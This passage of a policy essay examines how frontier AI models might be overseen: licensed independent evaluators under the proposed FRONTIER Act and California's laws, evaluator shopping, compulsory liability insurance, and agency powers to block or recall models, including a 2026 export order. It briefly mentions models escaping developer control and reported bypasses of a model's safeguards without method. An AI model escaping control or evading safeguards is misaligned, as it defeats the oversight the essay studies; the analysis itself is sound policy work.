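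The IVO uses its own methods, but Congress would set the standard. The IVO has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and evaluators multiply that loss by its probability. An evaluator who expects the model to bring $200 billion in benefits would accept a risk of just under 20 per cent, while one who expects $20 billion would accept just under 2 per cent. Two honest evaluators could disagree this much about identical test results. The definition therefore leaves much to the evaluator's opinion of AI in general, and regulations would have to narrow it before "adequate" meant the same thing to every IVO.

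The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't suppress it. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplement. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order against the model.

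Except in an emergency, the developer can ignore the IVO's advice. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, grant it access or respond to its report, but not for responding that it won't make the recommended changes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found a similar weakness in the bill's predecessor, the draft Great American AI Act.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves misleading, it strays from the plan in a way that impairs its work, it loses its independence, or its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to put criticism in writing.

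People harmed in a catastrophe could hardly ever sue an independent verification organisation (IVO), because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would enter a business in which one mistake could bring a claim thousands of times larger than their assets. But the immunity covers carelessness as well as bad luck, so the threat of losing its licence is almost the only thing that would push an IVO to be careful.

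King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising yet because it licenses organisations that can change their methods and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. That is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, but it depends on the Under Secretary being able to tell whether a plan is good or only looks impressive.

### California's two laws

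California is regulating evaluators before anyone has to hire them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such shield. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

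The state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, on terms that do not depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its management or operations. Grounds for suspension include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it does not have to publish a verdict on any model. Developers do not have to hire an IVO.

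The legislature removed much of the bill before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the July version, describes a seven-member commission that would have published two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a stricter one for safety. Under the final law, the agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

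AB 1405 covers people who audit compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so a lenient auditor can join the company once the audit is over.

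Connecticut had already enacted a pilot scheme that spring when California's governor signed SB 813, although Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the bill a first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

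| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Compulsory? | What the evaluator examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | Compliance with the act |
| California SB 813 | Client, from bodies the state designates | Client | No | Risks of an AI system |
| California AB 1405 | Client, from the state register | Client | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Compliance with state law |
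| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Yes for large developers, if Congress passes it | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | Yes for very large developers, if Congress passes it | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards |

California's laws create a profession of independent AI evaluators but guarantee it few customers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in MLex (2026), sees the laws as the groundwork for compulsory audits and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

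### Evaluator shopping

In each of these schemes, the company chooses its own evaluator. This allows evaluator shopping, in which a company looks for the evaluator most likely to approve its model or drops one that does not approve it.

Letting a developer choose which evaluation to publish makes undeserved approvals more likely, even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing the problem in an unsafe model. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 20 per cent chance of getting the model approved. If it can privately commission three independent evaluations and publish only the most favourable, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

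The more common form does not require a second evaluation. An evaluator who wants next year's contract softens a finding or accepts a poor excuse for missing data to please the client. Bullock predicts that Illinois's arrangement will by default produce a "race to the bottom" in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The pressure on an IVO could be severe because there are only about five customers at the top of the market. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but an IVO with two clients could lose half its business if one left.

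The FRONTIER Act addresses hidden reports by requiring IVOs to file every assessment with the government, but it doesn't prevent a developer from changing IVOs after a harsh assessment. It bans fees that depend on the result for compliance audits, but leaves the financial rules for IVOs to later regulation. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on the IVO market and threats to IVOs' independence. It would be useful to also require developers to explain publicly any change of evaluator and any disagreement that came before it, as companies listed on American stock exchanges already must when they change their financial auditor.

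Anthropic's June framework supports licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers who shop for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom. Under the terms of engagement quoted in the Californian committee's analysis, an evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. Apart from confidential information, it could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. That freedom matters because an evaluator that can publish criticism has a reputation to protect, and a developer that drops an evaluator after being criticised looks bad.

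A more thorough remedy takes the choice of evaluator away from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the evaluators. AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers judging the risk would lose money if they misjudged it.

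### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays evaluators comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the environmental regulator. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year field experiment on what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

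The sample, as 3ie describes it, was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
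- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes the old system as "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. They reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that about 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, a modest average change that came mostly from the worst polluters.

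This was a randomised trial with independent measurements, so there is little doubt that the package caused the improvement. It is much harder to tell which part was responsible, because each plant in the first group got the random auditor, the pooled fee and the threat of a repeat visit together. A government that copied only the pooled fee would be guessing that it would work without the other two.

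In Gujarat, companies hired the auditors whose reports could get them into trouble, and Illinois is about to create the same problem. The Gujarat auditors were professionals with a legal duty to measure correctly, but they still reported false readings just below the limit. The AI equivalent would be evaluations that place model after model slightly under the developer's danger threshold. Regulators should look for that pattern, which is easy to detect once enough reports exist.

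Other features of the experiment are harder to transfer. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. No such limit exists for loss of control, and two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model because the results depend on the tools, memory and computing budget they give it. Fathom cites OpenAI's playbook on outside evaluations for this point. Repeating a test under identical conditions would catch an evaluator who invented a result, but not one who chose a weak test. A second evaluator would have to design a stronger test to catch that, and the two might then disagree about which test was fair.

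Random assignment breaks up cosy relationships when there are many auditors, but with three IVOs and five developers, each pair would soon meet again. Developers would also reasonably object to opening their most valuable secrets to a body they had not chosen and might consider insecure, so the licence would need strict security requirements before any lots were drawn. And the plants had a regulator that could punish them when an honest report showed excess pollution, whereas in California an honest report might change nothing.

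Repeat checks seem the easiest part to borrow. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment from any licensed IVO at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If officials did this at random, and used a different IVO from the one the developer had hired, evaluators would write each report knowing that a competitor might check it. Developers could keep their right to choose an evaluator, and the state would not have to run a pool.

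### Public or private evaluators

A government could also employ the evaluators itself. In a 2024 study, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries, including nuclear power and the life sciences, and found that the best division of labour between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry. They concluded that the case for a public auditor grows with the size of the risk, the sensitivity of the information the auditor must see, and the cost of verifying what companies claim. Where all three are low, private auditors under public supervision are likely to be more efficient.

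For advanced AI, the rule divides the work according to how much access to the model the evaluator needs. In a black-box test, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a customer would. White-box tests give access to the model's internal parameters, and grey-box tests lie in between. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially grey-box and white-box ones, because those involve the gravest risks and the most sensitive secrets. Private firms could do the black-box tests, along with audits of governance and security, for which other industries have established methods.

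Nine cases can't prove the rule, since industries differ in many ways besides the three it considers. The reasoning is still sensible, but current proposals don't fit it very well. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private IVO would judge both the developer's governance and its handling of the most dangerous abilities, and government officials would read the reports. A public evaluator wouldn't have clients to lose, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and ministers or agency heads could pressure it in ways that a private firm might resist.

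### The objection that nobody knows how to do this yet

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 while it was in committee. According to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, the chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors' competence. She warned that a register without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust. An official list could make the problem worse by suggesting that the state vouches for people with no proven skill.

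A supporter from the Transparency Coalition answered at the same hearing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could build similar confidence in AI. The comparison is limited because accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules, and AI testing does not yet have such rules.

The timetable in the signed laws is a better reply, but it answers only part of the complaint. California's agency must publish its criteria for IVOs a year before the register opens, and must consider the standards that auditing and technical bodies have already developed. The criteria concern the evaluator's competence, staff and independence, so they will help clients avoid unqualified evaluators but won't define what counts as a safe model.

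Anthropic argued in 2024, in a passage that the Californian committee quotes, that the way to learn what a testing regime should require is "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Professions tend to develop standards through practice. This reasoning suits a voluntary scheme, in which a bad audit costs a company some money and everyone learns something from it. It applies less well when a certificate protects a company in court, because the people harmed by the product then bear the consequences of early mistakes.

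The Chamber's objection is weakest against compliance audits, because the developer's own framework supplies the standard and the auditor mainly needs access, patience and enough technical knowledge to recognise a skipped step. Even for these audits, Bullock points out that Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without giving any agency explicit power to define them for AI, and he wants federal regulators to write them. The objection is much stronger against a licensed body that declares a model's catastrophic risk acceptable. Outside evaluators can already produce detailed criticism, as METR did in October when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, but METR relied on access that Anthropic was free to refuse.

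## Liability insurance as a form of oversight

An insurer that covers an AI developer pays for the harm the developer causes, so it loses money if it mistakes a dangerous company for a safe one. An evaluator usually collects its fee even if its verdict is wrong. Several scholars want to use this difference to oversee AI. The law would make developers liable for the harm their models cause and require them to insure against it. Insurers would then examine each developer, set a price, and refuse cover to any that would not meet their conditions. In an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that Congress could add such a requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act.

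### Who is liable, and for what

Liability insurance covers only what a court could make the client pay, so what it covers depends on the liability rules. In most American accident cases, victims have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less than reasonable care. AI development has few settled practices, so the two sides would have to argue over what a careful developer does. Under strict liability, victims need to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous work such as blasting.

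Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause, even if they followed industry practice. The institute also objects to developers using contracts with business customers to shield themselves from liability. By contrast, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on California's policy report, would let developers, users and intermediaries divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to people outside the contract. LawAI's main argument for liability is that it grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know the cheapest effective ones.

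Insurers can cut their losses by preventing accidents or by helping clients win in court. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that this kind of oversight fails worst when insurers prefer courtroom tactics to prevention. He cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damning information. Strict liability leaves less to argue about in court, which makes prevention the better investment. But it also makes developers pay for harm even if they took every sensible precaution, which could discourage some useful releases.

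### Pricing a policy

Suppose a developer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing an insured loss of $10 billion. The insurer's expected loss is:

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion in damage. An insurer covering the full loss must collect at least $10 million a year to break even in the long run. If the developer adds a safeguard that halves the probability, the expected loss falls to $5 million a year. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, the safeguard is worth buying at any price below $5 million a year. An uninsured developer with only $2 billion to lose would value the same safeguard at 0.0005 × $2 billion, or $1 million a year.

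To calculate its expected loss from a catastrophe, an insurer needs to know the probability. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss from a $10 billion catastrophe could be anywhere from $100,000 to $100 million. Claims data would not narrow this range soon, because catastrophes are so rare.

Insurers charge extra for this kind of doubt, and for keeping capital ready. Trout reports that cyber premiums typically run from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum payout. After talking to insurers, he expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. At 6 per cent, the $10 billion policy would cost $600 million a year, and the $5 million saving from the safeguard would be less than 1 per cent of the premium. The developer would save much more by persuading the insurer that its risk was measurable. Weil welcomes the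 extra charge as a tax on opacity, since developers could reduce it by letting examiners in. But it might equally reward developers for producing reassuring documents.

### The argument for putting insurers in charge

Weil compares hired evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers shopped for an agency that would approve their securities. Insurers also want repeat business, but an insurer that underprices a risk to win a client loses money when the claims come in.

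Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they demand a serious test. An AI system, however, may harm people who have never used it.

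Under AI Frontiers' scheme, insurers could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation. That firm would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Each policy would cover the developer's whole operation for a year, but another frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

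Weil concedes that an insurer can't lose more than it owns. If a catastrophe would cost far more than that, the insurer has little more reason than a paid auditor to assess the risk accurately. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. As with regulatory markets, officials would still need some technical expertise. Weil also expects the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, to reduce the extreme risks. This is plausible for stolen weights or a system that escapes its developer's control, but less so for biological weapons, because a filter on questions about viruses would prevent few ordinary claims.

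### When insurance has worked

Insurance can also make clients less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works at a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research, argues that insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard under two conditions. Companies must already be taking too little care for a reason that insurers can correct, and insurers must have the means and the motive to correct it.

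Trout finds the most room to improve safety in catastrophes that hit third parties, because customers have less reason to punish a company for those. Insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they cover a few large clients for large sums and waiting for claims data would be too risky. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record. The pollution research he reviews fits this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless.

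He also examines how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe:

- **Nuclear accidents.** A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The government's estimate was one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer.
- **Cyberattacks.** The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion without upsetting the market, partly because policies limited or excluded the worst cases.
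- **Pandemics.** Life insurers had modelled them and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers of business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.
- **Terrorism.** American insurers typically included it at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport then saw its premium rise more than 275-fold relative to its cover.

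Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with poor data, but fail badly with dangers they never considered. On that basis, the AI risks already named in law are better candidates for insurance than risks nobody has thought of yet. But the four cases mostly show whether insurers charged enough, and that is easier than making clients safer. Cyber insurance, for example, could be profitable without preventing any attacks. The nuclear case is stronger evidence that insurance improves safety, because the insurers inspect each plant and charge more for the worse ones. However, a government regulator was inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed to the safety record.

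### A narrow requirement for frontier developers

Trout warns against a broad rule that makes many AI companies buy, say, $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outside insurer would lose money if the developer behaved badly.

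He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, of about $2 billion or more each, against specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and insurers would need a high rating for financial strength. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of such cover, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they failed to form one, the government would force insurers into a joint pool.

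The premium alone might not change developers' behaviour much. Ten per cent of $2 billion is $200 million a year, which Google or Microsoft could pay without altering its plans. Most of the effect would have to come from the policy's conditions, such as a requirement to fix a security fault before training continues. A mutual would also belong to the developers it was supposed to discipline. Each would have reason to police the others, since it would share the cost of their accidents, but all of them would want low premiums and undemanding rules.

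### Large and correlated losses

Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. That is well above the $1 billion of property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California, but far below the losses in the worst cases. For comparison, Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Smaller losses can also ruin an insurer if they happen at the same time. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million loss. Expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million only about once in 600 years. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and one fault hits them all, expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer now faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion bill. Because a few developers supply most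 of the market, an insurer can't easily reduce this risk by finding more clients.

### Slow courts and relaxed conditions

Premiums encourage a company to be careful only if claims arrive while it can still learn from them. People breathed asbestos fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. Trout adds that underwriters may underprice such risks because their successors will deal with the claims. A fraud carried out by an AI agent might produce a claim within months, but harm from a stolen model might take years to appear and longer to trace to the theft. Insurers also struggle to reduce losses from deliberate misuse by criminals, who change their methods.

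Where insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, Trout expects them to base premiums on cruder measures, such as the size of the business. That would still discourage developers from deploying models too widely, but it would do little to make each model safer. Insurers can also require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

Competition can weaken those conditions. An insurer entering a new market has reason to charge too little and ask few questions, because early clients bring data and market share. A developer could then shop for a lenient insurer, as it might for a lenient evaluator, and the insurer might not discover its mistake for years. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer. Under a negligence rule, however, a monopoly insurer might resist better safety standards, because they would raise the level of care that courts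 expected of all its clients.

### Nuclear pools and public backstops

In the 1950s, American utilities faced the problem of uninsurable losses and were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 directed liability to them and, as Reddy explains in an essay on the act, required them to buy as much private insurance as was available. The government promised to help with losses above that amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own nuclear engineers.

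The nuclear scheme also lets the government charge the operators of all licensed reactors after an accident at any one. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a similar proposal for AI, under which frontier developers would jointly owe whatever damages the responsible company could not pay. Suppose one of six developers causes $50 billion of harm and can pay only $20 billion. The other five would owe $6 billion each. That gives each developer a strong reason to report a reckless competitor, though a careful developer could still go bankrupt because of a rival it could not stop.

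*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, through which private investors could take on part of the loss. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Government can also share the cost, as it does for terrorism under a 2002 law that caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. Free public cover would make developers less careful, so Trout suggests charging for it according to risk. Officials would then have to estimate the same probabilities that private insurers could not. Insurers have stayed cautious even in the nuclear pool, where maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

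### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Companies can already buy cover for ordinary AI failures. According to AI Frontiers, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, Lloyd's underwriters back policies for chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers cover deepfake fraud. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes start-ups and specialty insurers starting to offer cover that larger insurers don't.

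Those gaps are growing. In 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most AI mistakes seen so far, since few policies mentioned AI and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers responded by writing exclusions, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November 2026. A think-tank study described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers had still not addressed AI in their wording in September, which leaves customers to dispute their claims later. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it, and that standard cybersecurity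 controls had not helped in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If she is right about the controls, insurers can't simply reuse the conditions they attach to cyber policies.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout finds that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover such incidents (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak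 evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

If cover became compulsory while insurers were still withdrawing, their refusal could shut a developer down. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a precedent from shipping. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability insurance, and when ships carrying Iranian oil could not get it, Iran's exports plummeted. Weil thinks a developer slowing down because of its premium is evidence that the system is working. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. Weil's view is persuasive when the insurer has found a real danger, but an insurer may also refuse cover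 because it dislikes uncertainty, and the developer would have no obvious way to appeal.

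## Public agencies with the power to stop a model

A public agency with blocking power would halt a developer deliberately, under a law that lists the grounds for doing so, whereas an insurer can halt one by refusing to cover it and doesn't have to give a reason. The law's drafters have to decide what triggers action (a failed test, a missing report, an accident), who has to prove what, which remedies the agency can use, and how fast they take effect.

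### Before training, before release or afterwards

Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need permission before training a model. Officials would know how much compute the developer planned to use, how well it guarded its computers and how it had behaved in the past, but nobody would know what the model could do. Under an approval scheme, the developer could train the model but would need officials to examine it before release. A power of recall would let officials withdraw a model that people were already using. The evidence would be much better by then, because it would include what the model had done, but some of the harm might already have happened.

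When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be with AI, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. An approval scheme normally puts the burden on the developer, and the model stays off the market while the developer and the agency argue. In a recall, the agency normally has to prove its case, and the model stays in use until the dispute is settled.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous (all the figures here are invented). An agency that blocks any model whose developer can't prove it safe might stop 45 of the 50, along with 95 harmless ones. An agency that has to prove danger first might stop 30 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. Requiring proof of safety therefore blocks 15 more dangerous models and 76 more harmless ones, so it is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much damage as blocking a harmless one.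 The ratio is surely far higher for a model that might help to start a pandemic, but it may not be for one that might lead to some extra fraud.

### Anthropic's four grounds for action

Anthropic's June framework offers lawmakers a range of options for blocking unsafe models. The company calls the question difficult and says that governments could begin with a lighter version. Under the main option, an agency reads the developer's system cards and risk reports and the independent evaluations, and can act if it finds any of four violations:

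- The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified, or was not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment, or the independent evaluation, found that its models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards running.

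All but the last of these concern the evidence about the model rather than the model itself, so a developer gains nothing by withholding information. If it withholds a report, or gives the evaluator only two days with the model, the agency can act without showing that the model is dangerous.

Once the required paperwork is complete, the agency has much less power to stop a model, because one of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would prevent it from acting on its own view of the risk. If the developer and a competent evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who disagreed could not stop it. Anthropic also hopes that a government body will eventually be able to carry out evaluations itself. The government's own finding would then presumably count as an independent evaluation, and the safeguard would restrict the agency much less.

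The agency could seek fines for releasing a model with inadequately mitigated risks, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. The ban is probably the most useful. A frontier developer that can't release its next model falls further behind its rivals each month, so it has a strong reason to restore the evaluator's access, and its existing customers can keep using its current models. But the model involved in the violation also stays available, except in extreme cases.

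In one version of the design, the agency would have to sue for each remedy, but it could use a fast track or seek a temporary order when a catastrophe is imminent. An ordinary lawsuit could take so long that the developer would have replaced the disputed model before a judge ruled.

Amodei writes that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, but his comparison with the FAA, which certifies aircraft in advance, makes Anthropic's framework sound stricter than it is. Under the framework, a developer would publish a system card when it released a model, and the agency would check what the developer had published for violations. The agency could therefore only recall a model after its release, unless the developer was already under a ban.

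### Tests without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days earlier, does require an examination before release. Once CAISI had the expertise and staff, it would evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

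Khan points out that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Suppose the law gives CAISI 45 days to evaluate each model, and CAISI has three teams that each need 30 days per evaluation. If five companies submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes three evaluations by day 30 but needs until day 60 for the other two, so those two models are released before their evaluations are finished. A developer that knew about the queue could time its submission to avoid a full evaluation.

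Without a deadline, an underfunded agency could block models simply by being slow. A law can set a deadline and still give the agency a veto. Under American drug law, for example, a company may start testing a new medicine on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders a hold.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that federal testing can shift the emphasis towards preventing harm. An evaluator without a veto could contribute to that, because a developer that ignored its published advice would look reckless in court after an accident. The blueprint's one firm sanction is that federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Read literally, though, this rule requires only that an evaluation has taken place, so a model with a bad result would meet it.

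The US government asks for less than either company does. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and does not consider biological weapons or loss of control. The order states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

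Early access still has some value. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's owners can use the 30 days to repair some of them. But the order gives officials no new way to stop a developer that declines to take part, or one that takes part and then ignores what officials find.

### The Fable 5 order

Less than two weeks later, the same government restricted access to two models anyway. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 13 June the Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, reportedly because officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

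The department used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from other countries. American law can also treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so such an order can cover foreign citizens in California as well as users abroad. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company withdrew both models to comply. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, presumably because the company could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

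The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The order worked well as an emergency stop. The models were offline within four days of their release, and an agency that had to go to court first would probably have taken longer. But limiting foreign access was a poor way to deal with the reported danger, because if users can get round a model's safeguards, an American criminal can do so as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic also said that it had received no specific details of the government's concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). Without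 those details, the company can't easily repair the fault.

The executive order had not ruled any of this out. Its clause on licensing limits only what one section of the order authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The government could therefore stop a model in June 2026, but no law set out which dangers justified doing so or what a developer had to show to get its model back. Any such law would also need some protection against arbitrary use of the power.

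### California's recommendations

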